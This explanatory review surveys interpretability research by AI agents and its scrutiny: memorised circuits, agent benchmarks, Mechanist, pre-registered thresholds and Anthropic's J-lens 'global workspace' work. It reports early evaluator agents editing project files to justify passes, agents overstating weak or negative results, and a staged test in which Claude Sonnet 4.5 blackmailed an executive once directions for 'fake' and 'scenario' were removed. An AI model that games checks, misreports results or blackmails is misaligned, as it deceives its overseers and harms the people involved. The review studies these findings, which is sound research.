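A language model's training text can include the papers an agent is supposed to reproduce. When the group asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experiments, the model named all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads with the correct layer and head numbers. GPT-5, the judge, was less accurate and wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

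An agent may agree with a human account without having derived it from experiments, and this is easy to miss. Claude could recite the published findings about one circuit, but it never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task. Its explanations were imperfect, and most used different words from the original paper. For the circuit that tracks items in boxes, Claude said it did not know the published account, but it guessed a broadly similar algorithm from a single example.

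To find out whether Claude relied on its experiments, the group corrupted the results before Claude saw them:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 Claude saw the real results, and at α = 1 it saw only shuffled ones. The scores of both the agent and the baseline fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so Claude needed the experiments. If it had been reciting the circuit from memory, its score would have stayed the same. Below 0.7 the scores hardly changed, perhaps because Claude filled the gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise. The test covered only the indirect-object task, so it does not show how much Claude's guesses contributed elsewhere.

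### Errors in the human accounts

Some disagreements between the agent and the published accounts came from problems in the accounts. Tigges and colleagues labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that behaviour. The group evaluating the agent then checked the head on 150 samples of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may fit better on the indirect-object sentences for which Tigges and colleagues proposed it, but it is too broad as a general description of the head.

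The group found similar problems in the circuit that tracks items in boxes. In the published account, 40 of its heads fetch the correct item. The group used 500 prompts to examine what heads attend to, which words they promote, and how patching them affects the answer, and several of the 40 did not behave as that role implies. Scoring agents by their agreement with people counts such discoveries as mistakes.

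### Circuits with known answers

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, reduced both problems by using networks whose true function they knew. They took 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow short written programs for tasks such as counting, sorting and matching. They used these programs to label the role of each of the 163 components. These circuits are much less famous than the indirect-object circuit, which Khan and colleagues left out because language models may remember it.

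Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, examines one component at a time. It observes the component's activations, proposes a hypothesis, and tests it by intervening on the network. If the test fails, it proposes another hypothesis, up to a limit of three. At the end, it gives each component one of five role labels, describes what the component does, and states the task of the whole circuit. They ran HyVE with four models.

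| Model | Correct role labels | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct circuit tasks | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The label scores make the agents look better than they are, because 72 of the 163 components are labelled "mapper" and an agent that always gave that answer would score 44%. The description scores are more informative. A partly correct description scores 0.5, and the best model averaged only 0.59. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the descriptions, which could have biased the grades towards their own output, but Khan and colleagues used the lower of the two grades and found substantial agreement with human graders on a sample.

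Khan and colleagues also rated each step of the agents' reasoning from 0 to 2 for 17 components. The three commercial models' hypotheses almost always followed from their observations, averaging 1.94. The models were worse at designing tests. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71 for its test plans, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. But almost half of GPT-5.4's code crashed, so many of its tests produced no evidence.

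One weak plan was for a network that flags spam keywords. The agent suspected that a component combined information from earlier words. It planned to change the component's activations at the spam words and see whether performance dropped. A drop would show that the component matters, but not that it combines information. The component actually detects each keyword separately.

### Right answers without causal evidence

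An agent can reach the right answer without testing it, so checking the answer alone doesn't show whether the agent tested it. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the circuits. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Claude Code was free to choose its own procedure. Each identified the circuit's task in 77% of cases, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it guessed the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

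When Khan and colleagues removed the testing step from HyVE, the share of circuit tasks that Gemini identified fell from 83% to 69%, and Claude's share fell from 75% to 65%. GPT-5.4 lost only three points and Qwen only one. A model's first guess is often right in these small networks, but without a test it is still only a hypothesis about the mechanism, and guessing may work less well in networks that do something less familiar.

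HyVE was also tested on a circuit with ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Other researchers had published the circuit after the reported training cutoffs of the agents' models, so the agents were less likely to be recalling it from training. Three people rated the agents' descriptions.

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
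| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions of the small networks but did worst here. The circuit includes components that look important through the logit lens, but intervening on them has little effect. Gemini often treated the logit-lens result as causal evidence, the same error human researchers have made with probes. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but they show that success on small networks does not guarantee success on a real language model.

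### When agents misread their measurements

Agents also make mistakes with simpler evidence, such as a list of activations. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find features for 20 concepts, including cats, Portuguese text and clinical symptoms. The agents searched sparse autoencoder dictionaries for Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, each with 131,072 features. They wrote their own test texts, received the features' activations on those texts, and submitted one feature per concept.

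Tan and colleagues compared each submission with a feature chosen by experts. The rank score measures how prominent the feature is among all features when the model reads text about the concept:

rank score = 100 × 2r_E / (r_A + r_E)

Here r_A and r_E are the average positions of the agent's and the expert's features in a list sorted by activation. A score of 100 means the two features are equally prominent. The activation score measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from other texts, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the steering score, Tan and colleagues steered the model with the feature and measured how much more the output expressed the concept. They then subtracted the effect of a random direction or of no steering, whichever was larger.

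| Agent | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.6 | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
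| GPT-5.5 | 54.3 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The scores are averages over three runs, and the top three differ by less than the variation between runs. The best agents were almost as good as the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts, but only about half as good at finding features that steer the model. Part of this gap comes from the benchmark's design. The agents' tool only reported activations, so they could see what a feature responded to but could not test steering before submitting it. Some of the expert features, however, came from a public collection of features for steering.

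The design does not explain the cases where agents had the right evidence and misread it. Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature that responds to Portuguese, and tested its candidate on the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature's activation was 3.81 on the Portuguese sentence and 4.50 on the English one. Claude submitted it anyway, and adding the feature did not make the model write any Portuguese. GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature that responds to clinical symptoms, and chose one with an activation of 70.25 on a medical history without any symptoms. GLM-5.2 dismissed this activation as negligible in its report, although the activation showed that the feature responds to the format of medical documents.

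The same model can also interpret such evidence correctly. When looking for a feature for the concept of a cat, Opus 5 found one with an activation of 32.92 on sentences about cats. It then tested phrases that contain the letters "cat" but aren't about cats, and the activation was 44.00 for "Copycat killer" and 24.54 for "Catalytic converter". It concluded that the feature detects the letters and rejected it.

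An agent can get a low score for a good feature. GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the expert feature (88.8 against 85.0). The feature scored only 4.0 for rank because it activated weakly compared with other features. The expert feature is one good answer, and the benchmark partly measures how closely an agent's choice resembles it.

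### Checking whole projects by running them

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 whole interpretability projects, including their code and data. In ten, an agent tried to reproduce an established result, such as the indirect-object circuit. In another ten, an agent investigated an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. People had written the remaining ten.

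Bai and colleagues built an automatic evaluator, MechEvalAgent, on Claude Code. It checks whether a project's conclusions match its recorded results, whether the code runs, and whether the work followed its own plan. A fresh session then repeats the experiments from the plan and the code, without access to the report, and the new numbers must fall within 5% of the originals. The evaluator also tests whether the finding holds on another model and on new data. It assessed every project three times, and a project that failed a check in any of the three assessments was counted as failing it.

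More than 90% of the human and agent projects combined failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. On average, the agents did only slightly worse than the humans, passing 75.0% of the checks in their replications and 75.7% in their open-ended projects, compared with 78.9% for the human projects. The largest difference was in statistics. None of the 20 agent projects passed the check for reporting how uncertain its main results were, compared with 60% of the human ones.

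The 90% figure exaggerates the problem. The reproducibility checks count errors in individual blocks of code, which agents often fixed in the next block. They also penalise repetitive code, and human reviewers agreed with the evaluator on that check in only 30 to 40% of cases.

Other failures did affect the conclusions. When the agent tried to reproduce the indirect-object circuit, it found a circuit that retained −4.2% of the full model's performance, meaning that on average the circuit scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. The agent still reported that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published result. In a project on how models recognise unanswerable questions, ablating the agent's circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components, but the agent still claimed that the circuit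 was important.

Some errors did not favour the agent's conclusion. In the acronym project, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's output and the full model's, without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The evaluator got 0.72 with the full data.

The evaluator has weaknesses too. Three of the researchers reviewed the projects with the same checklist, one reviewer per project, and agreed with the evaluator on more than 80% of the checks. The evaluator found 67 of the 87 failures that the researchers found, and 51 that they had missed. In one of the failures it missed, the agent had presented a figure from a single translation task as though it applied to all the tasks. Early versions of the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although their instructions forbade this.

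When Bai and colleagues stopped the evaluator from running code, or gave it only the written report, its agreement with the human reviewers fell to about 45% on average. A plausible report is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the work behind it. Running the code is less useful for judging how far a finding applies. A finding passes the checks on a new model or new data if a single example works, and the evaluator can try up to three alternatives. All the agent projects passed, but this is only weak evidence that their findings generalise.

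### Mechanist

Later in 2026, researchers used agents to look for new mechanisms. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe a system that works in four stages:

1. A hypothesis agent searches a database of about 13,000 interpretability studies and a larger one covering other sciences, and proposes a hypothesis.
2. An experiment agent designs and runs the tests, using a library of 32 methods.
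3. A verification agent checks that the data and metrics are sound and that each reported number comes from a completed experiment. If the evidence supports the conclusion, the agent tests whether it still holds with other methods, datasets or models.
4. If problems remain, an iteration agent sends the work back for revision, with the help of a separate review by GPT-5.4.

The verification stage addresses several known weaknesses, including made-up numbers and conclusions that hold for only one model. However, all four agents in the case studies ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so the agent that checked the work could overlook the same problems as the agent that did it.

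Wang and colleagues (not the team that found the indirect-object circuit) present four case studies. One concerns subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they seem unrelated to it. Mechanist trained a "teacher" model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only the answers that GPT-4o judged safe, and trained a "student" model on them. The student then gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of questions that combined text and images, compared with 20.3% for the untrained student and 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher.

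The difference is large, but its cause is uncertain. GPT-4o may have let through some subtly bad advice, which the student could then have learned in the ordinary way. The main text also names Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher, while the appendix names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This matters because the standard experiment starts the teacher and the student from the same model. The appendix is also inconsistent about the student's training questions. It says in one place that they came from the laboratory safety benchmark that supplied the teacher's training data, and in another that they were independent of it.

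The second case study is about belief. Suppose a prompt says that James believes the World Cup final is in Los Angeles, but it is in New Jersey. A model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is, and "Los Angeles" when asked what James believes. In Pythia-1B, Mechanist identified one attention head that matters for questions about James's belief and three that matter for questions about the facts. Ablating the single head reduced accuracy on beliefs from 86% to 34%. Ablating the other three reduced accuracy on facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%. Ablating random heads had little effect.

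These are interventions with sensible controls, and Wang and colleagues report similar heads in Pythia-2.8B and in another family of models, OLMo. They call the result a "mechanism theory of belief", but the ablations don't support a claim that strong. Every prompt mentions the answer that James believes. A head that copies an answer from the prompt, together with others that favour facts learned in training, would therefore produce the same results without representing anyone's beliefs. Researchers could test this by replacing James's belief with a misprinted sign or a wrong caption.

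The third case study uses these heads to improve the models' answers. A probe classifies each question, and the system strengthens the matching heads. This raised accuracy by 15.3 points in a model with 410 million parameters, 8.8 points in Pythia-1B and 3.5 points in Pythia-2.8B. A hint in the prompt raised accuracy by at most 3.1 points. The advantage over the hint shrank as the models grew, and these results do not show whether any of it would remain in a commercial model.

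In the fourth, Mechanist tried to make Evo2-7B, a model that generates DNA sequences, produce genes for proteins with more alpha helices (a common spiral structure). It picked a suitable feature from an existing sparse autoencoder and strengthened it. Average helical content rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, whereas strengthening a random feature left it at 43.2%. Strengthening the chosen feature further left fewer sequences that could code for a protein. These results are good evidence that the feature influences the output, but the helix figures come from software that predicts protein structure, not from laboratory measurements.

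### How far people have checked Mechanist

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave Mechanist, Claude Code and an earlier system called AI Scientist the main claims of 16 interpretability papers and asked them to test the claims without opening the papers or their code. Three human experts scored Mechanist between 83% and 92% on its use of data, design, execution and analysis, roughly 9 to 13 points ahead of Claude Code and 31 to 38 points ahead of AI Scientist. Two language models also ranked Mechanist first, though by smaller margins.

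These scores measure how well Mechanist conducts an experiment, for example whether it intervenes before making a causal claim, and not the share of papers it reproduced correctly. The models may have read some of the papers during training, though they could not open them during the test. Above all, the scores concern known results, so they only indirectly support the four new ones. The evidence for those comes from Mechanist's own runs and the developers' account of them. Wang and colleagues have released the code, but repeating the case studies would also require the data, which they say they will publish.

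### Results from older models

Several of these findings are about models that developers have since replaced. The comparison between the agent and the one-shot baseline used Claude Opus 4.1, and a newer model might make better use of the freedom to run its own experiments. Khan and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Mechanist's case studies used Claude Opus 4.7. All of these models have successors, as do some in the September benchmark.

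The September benchmark includes two pairs of successive models, which give a rough idea of how much a new version helps. Claude Opus 5 scored 65.4 overall, compared with 62.6 for Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.3, compared with 54.3 for GPT-5.5. Both gains are about three points, but scores varied between runs by about five points for Opus 4.8 and three for GPT-5.5, so neither gain is clearly larger than chance variation. Across the agents, the benchmark score did rise with a general index of model ability (a rank correlation of 0.80).

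Some results don't depend on which model the agent uses. The 42% figure for the previous-token head is a measurement of Pythia-160M, so it is the same whichever agent prompted someone to measure it.

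## What do these patterns predict about the next result?

The best-known interpretability claims have often been narrowed in similar ways, so a reader can guess where a new claim is weakest. The guess rests on a few famous cases, and it is useful only if the reader can name an experiment that could prove it wrong.

### A procedure for a new claim

Suppose a team finds that adding a certain vector to a chat model's activations makes its replies more polite, and writes that "the model represents politeness along this direction". A reader can start by listing what that sentence implies: that there is only one such direction, that it works on prompts the team did not try, and that the model relies on it when it is polite without steering.

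The next step is to state the weaker claim that the evidence already supports, which is that adding this vector to this model made its replies more polite on the tested prompts. The reader then looks for the easiest experiment whose result would depend on which claim is true. Here, the team could delete the direction from the activations on prompts that normally get a polite reply, which requires no new training. If the replies stay polite, the strong claim is wrong about either causation or uniqueness. If they turn blunt, the strong claim has passed this test, and the team can search for a second direction that works as well.

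| Part of the claim | Typical wording | What the evidence often supports | A cheap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | "The circuit for X" | One set of components is enough for X | Ablate the set and search again in the rest of the model |
| Scope | "Language models do X this way" | This model does, on prompts of this form | Reword the prompts, then try a larger model |
| Cause | "The model uses this feature for X" | One can read X off the activations | Remove the feature, and compare with removing random directions |

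Joshi and colleagues offer authors a checklist that covers much of the same ground:

1. State exactly what you measured, such as a probe's accuracy at detecting plurals in layer 8.
2. State which rung of the causal ladder your method reaches.
3. State which rung your claim needs.
4. If the claim needs a higher rung than the method reaches, add experiments or weaken the wording, for example from "implements" to "correlates with".
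5. List the alternatives you have not ruled out, such as a probe that responds to the length of a word and not to the concept.
6. List what you varied to test robustness, such as prompt templates, random seeds and types of ablation.
7. State what the claim applies to, such as subject-verb agreement in English in GPT-2 small, and claim nothing beyond that.

They also suggest running patching experiments in both directions. Restoring a component in a corrupted run shows whether it is sufficient, and corrupting it in an intact run helps show whether it is necessary. For the scope item, Trott gives sample claims, such as that heads with a certain function appear halfway through the layers in a named list of models. A claim in that form is easy to check against the next model.

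Some uses don't need the strong claim. Joshi and colleagues note that a classifier only needs features that keep two classes separable, and steering may only need the right group of directions. Editing a single fact, they add, requires the individual elements. A reader who only wants to classify text can skip some of the tests.

The checklist asks authors to list alternatives, but not to say which result would make them give up the claim. So an author whose circuit reproduces 70% of a behaviour can decide after seeing the number that it counts as a success.

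### Fixing the threshold in advance

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried to prevent this by setting four numerical thresholds before the analysis. The main subject was a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets. An explanation of the network had to pass all four tests:

- Its outputs had to match the network's, with an average difference (a measure called KL divergence) below 0.0001.
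- Its weights had to match the network's to within an error of 0.001, after allowing for rearrangements that leave the network's behaviour unchanged.
- Its predictions of what happens when someone patches a single component had to correlate above 0.99 with the measured effects.
- Its predictions of the damage from ablating a single component had to correlate above 0.99 with the measured damage.

McCann argues that a claim that misses such a threshold has failed in a specific way, so nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one. The explanation missed the first threshold, with a difference 1.74 times the limit.

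The explanation passed the other tests, but McCann acknowledges that it could not have failed them, because it was the trained network itself, simplified and annotated. Its weights therefore matched automatically. For the patching test, McCann had planned to predict effects with a quick estimate based on gradients. Across five copies of the network, the correlation between these predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, whose predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from small numerical errors. The correlation rose above 0.9995.

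Fixing a threshold in advance keeps an author from lowering it later, but the author can still choose a measurement that any explanation would pass. The author should therefore also write down how a wrong explanation would miss the threshold.

The same tests were harder to pass when McCann used the explanation of one copy to predict the behaviour of others. The correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69, which is a clear failure. McCann says this is because separately trained copies compute the same function but store it in activations that are rotated relative to each other. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy was worse than useless on another, but after one corrective rotation it worked almost as well as on the original. McCann found the same in nine copies of Pythia-70M and has not tested models with more than 10 billion parameters.

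### Circuit tracing, looked at afterwards

In March 2025, Anthropic published the circuit-tracing work behind the two-part account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found the features in a more readable substitute for parts of the model, graphed the links between them, and tested the graphs by changing features in the original model.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" states several limits of its attribution graphs. The method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples came from these successes. The graphs did not explain why attention heads attend where they do, and each one described a single prompt.

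The procedure would have rated the causal part of these claims strongest, because the researchers had intervened on the model, and the parts about uniqueness and scope weaker. In one example, the model chose a rhyme word before writing the line that ends with it. A reader could have predicted that other methods would also find this planning in similar models, but that it might not appear in every model.

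Later results fit this prediction. In July 2026, another group at Anthropic used a different method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced the planned word "fight" with "light" inside the model, the line ended in "morning light", so the change also affected the word before the rhyme word. Outside Anthropic, a group led by Neel Nanda tried to reproduce the poetry result on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and failed.

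This is only a weak test of the procedure, because the outcome was known before anyone applied it. The failure on Qwen may also be due to a mistake by the experimenters or a less capable model, as Nanda acknowledges. Rival accounts of addition don't show that the procedure can predict results either, since researchers had published some of them for other models before the circuit-tracing work appeared.

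### The global workspace: what the researchers showed

The couplet experiment comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The title refers to a neuroscience theory that a thought becomes conscious when the brain puts it in a shared "workspace" that many specialised processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have something with a similar function, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

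Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A small change to an activation in a middle layer changes the activations in the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how strongly each number in the final layer responds to each number in the middle one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. They then read an activation h as

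word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where W is the model's own matrix for turning final activations into token scores. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The older logit lens is the same calculation without J.

Each word in the vocabulary thus gets a direction in each layer. The "J-space" consists of the activations one can build by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

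To test whether the model uses the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one word's direction for another's. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". After they swapped "spider" for "ant", the completion changed to "6". Neither word appears in the prompt or the answer. On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

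They also built representations of the unstated concepts without using the lens, and split each one into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected for 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest, which was much larger, did so for 28%, or 6% when they held the J-space at its normal values.

Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was working on a Spanish passage. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The researchers conclude that the J-space is used for flexible reasoning, while "automatic" tasks bypass it.

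### What each route would predict

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its body. The title states that these representations "form a global workspace", and the public announcement, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), uses a similar phrase. The body claims to find only some of the brain's architectural features and describes the J-lens as an approximate and incomplete view of the workspace.

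Anthropic's global workspace paper received unusual scrutiny before it appeared. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026) exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic as it revised the report, partly in response to their questions. Anthropic also invited Nanda to write *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. Nanda accepts that models store intermediate results in a shared space and that the J-lens gives useful access to it, but he is less sure about the detailed properties of that space and gives no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain.

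The evidence supports the claim that the J-space carries most of the effect in the tasks the researchers tested, but not the stronger claim that flexible reasoning runs only through the J-space. The easiest way to distinguish these claims is to repeat the split on a new kind of task.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) separately exchanged the J-space part of the relevant activation and the rest of it, in a task where a model weighs evidence and then accepts or rejects. The model accepted in 46.7% of cases before any exchange. Exchanging only the J-space part left the rate between 45.0% and 46.7%. Exchanging only the rest lowered it to zero, as did exchanging the whole activation, while a random change of the same size lowered it only to 35.0%. In this task, the information that determined the decision lay outside the J-space.

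*MicroLens* (2026) reports something similar for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. Swapping J-lens directions worked for facts, but it worked in at most 7% of cases when the model had to give an antonym or a translation. Pasting in the whole activation for the new word worked in 80 to 88% of cases, so the activation contained the information, but swapping J-lens directions usually failed to transfer it.

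Defenders of the strong reading could reply that these tasks are automatic. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they cannot predict whether a task will use the J-space, and suggest that independence from the J-space could define what counts as automatic in a model. Under that definition, no result could disprove the claim that flexible reasoning needs the J-space, because any exception would count as automatic. Researchers could avoid this problem by sorting a list of tasks into flexible and automatic before running the experiments.

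It is also unclear whether the results hold for other developers' models, since the main experiments used Anthropic's own. In Nanda's replication on Qwen, the results for several languages held up, and the link between the J-space and what the model reports was positive but weak. The arithmetic and poetry results failed. On two-step facts, exchanging the final answer always worked better than exchanging the intermediate concept. Gurnee and colleagues had relied on a comparison of this kind in Sonnet 4.5 to show that the model uses the intermediate concept before it computes the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions given to Qwen were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that already have closely related directions.

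The division between early and late layers has carried over better. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found it in Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes both images and text, even when the researchers built the lens from a single prompt. Nanda also found it in Qwen 3.6, though less cleanly. The finding that some information enters the J-space only when a task needs it may carry over less well. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found this pattern in Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same layers several times. The lens showed a passage's language only when the task needed it. In a version fine-tuned for reasoning, the lens showed the language whether or not the task needed it.

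The causal evidence is the strongest part of the paper, because the exchanges change specific answers and the random controls do not. Some of the structural evidence is more doubtful. Gurnee and colleagues report that the model's MLP layers amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and take this as a sign that the model broadcasts the contents of the J-space. But *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the lens favours directions that grow across layers and behave consistently in different contexts, so the strong amplification may partly reflect how the lens selects directions.

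Another risk is that a pattern across layers comes from the lens rather than the model. In *Looped Transformers*, content seemed to build up with depth in a model called Huginn, but the trend came from differences in how far each layer was from the point the lens was reading toward. Gurnee and colleagues raise a related worry that their early layers may look nearly empty only because they are furthest from the output. As a check, they fed the model a mixture of two country names and found, without using the lens, that it settled on one of them at about the depth where the J-space fills up.

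The blackmail experiment also needs careful interpretation. In a staged scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, it never did in 180 attempts. After the researchers removed about 28 J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", it blackmailed the executive in 13 of 180. Nanda notes that the removal may simply have stopped the model from writing that the scenario was a test, which would have changed the rest of its reasoning.

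These patterns suggest three forecasts, all of them inferences:

- The claim about flexible reasoning will narrow to certain kinds of content, mainly facts and concepts with one-word names. An extended lens that also handles phrases would count against this if it explained the antonym and evidence-weighing results without anyone redefining "automatic".
- Exchanging intermediate concepts will work for two-step facts in other large models, but less reliably in small ones. Success rates as high in a model of 4 billion parameters as in Sonnet 4.5 would count against this, and so would repeated failures in models as capable as Sonnet 4.5.
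- The exchanges will hold up better than the evidence for broadcasting. If J-lens directions were still amplified far more than other directions chosen for equally strong growth, the forecast would be wrong.

### Results from AI agents

Forecasts about research by AI agents rest on less evidence, because few people have retested agents' findings. Agents' documented weaknesses still suggest where their claims will be narrowed, and human researchers share some of these weaknesses.

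An agent that has read about a mechanism during training may find it again and stop looking. Agents' replications of famous circuits will therefore probably agree with the published accounts too often and report few alternatives. This prediction would be wrong if agents contradicted the published account, or found a second circuit, as often for famous mechanisms as for obscure ones. Agents can challenge an existing account, as did the agent whose experiments cast doubt on the label of a "previous-token" head.

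Most of the agent work that has been checked was on small networks, where researchers know the answers or can run many experiments. Agents' descriptions of larger models will probably need more correction than their benchmark scores suggest. If a benchmark on small networks ranked agents in the same order as tests on large models, that would be evidence against this prediction. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop from first place to last on Llama-3-8B is one case that fits it.

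When agents misread a measurement, their causal claims are likely to be affected most, because an agent that treats a list of promoted words as proof of a component's effect will write "controls" where "correlates with" is correct. Someone could test this by scoring agents' and people's claims with the same scheme, without telling the scorer who wrote them. The prediction would be wrong if agents claimed more than their methods supported no more often than people did.

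Agents can also run the same study many times, and they or their users can report only the best run. If a method has a 5% chance of producing an impressive but false result each time, the chance of at least one such result in 20 runs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A reader who sees only the best run cannot tell a false result from a real finding. If this kind of selective reporting is common, reruns will give weaker results on average than the published ones. Reruns that match the published numbers would be evidence that authors are reporting typical results.

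However, agents greatly reduce the time and money needed to check claims. Nanda reports that a coding agent given the workspace paper reproduced the J-lens fairly well, though he recommends checking its work. His group used 25 prompts instead of 1,000. Building a lens for a model with 397 billion parameters from four prompts took about an hour on eight processors. Joshi and colleagues spent about $139 in total on the language models that scored claims for their audit.

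Easy checks could shorten the time between a claim and its first correction, which took years for some older methods. An advance copy let Nanda have a partial replication ready when the workspace paper came out. But checks help only if someone runs them, and agents may produce new claims faster than they check old ones. The forecast would be wrong if most findings by agents still had no independent rerun a year from now.

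### What the record cannot predict

The record can't be used to estimate the probability that a particular claim will be narrowed, because it covers famous cases and no base rate exists. The procedure can identify the weakest part of a claim, but a specific figure, such as a 70% chance that a new result will be narrowed, would be made up.

Predicting only that a claim will be narrowed is also too easy to be informative, because almost any finding fails on some prompt or in some model. Forecasters should name a test and the result they expect, and count a success only if the test gives that result. They should also record the claims they expected to hold.

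Claims can also widen again, as the account of modular addition did when later work found a common computation beneath the Clock and the Pizza. The workspace claim might widen too. Nanda's group found that Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean" appear in Qwen's J-space at ambiguous sentences, such as the first line of an unfamiliar poem. When the group steered the model away from these phrases, it took a pun literally more often. If the result holds up, the J-space may contain labels for what the model is about to do, as well as the intermediate results that Gurnee and colleagues emphasised. Nanda calls the finding preliminary, and the group chose the test sentences because the phrases were prominent in them. An easy next test would be to steer with equally strong but unrelated phrases on randomly chosen sentences.
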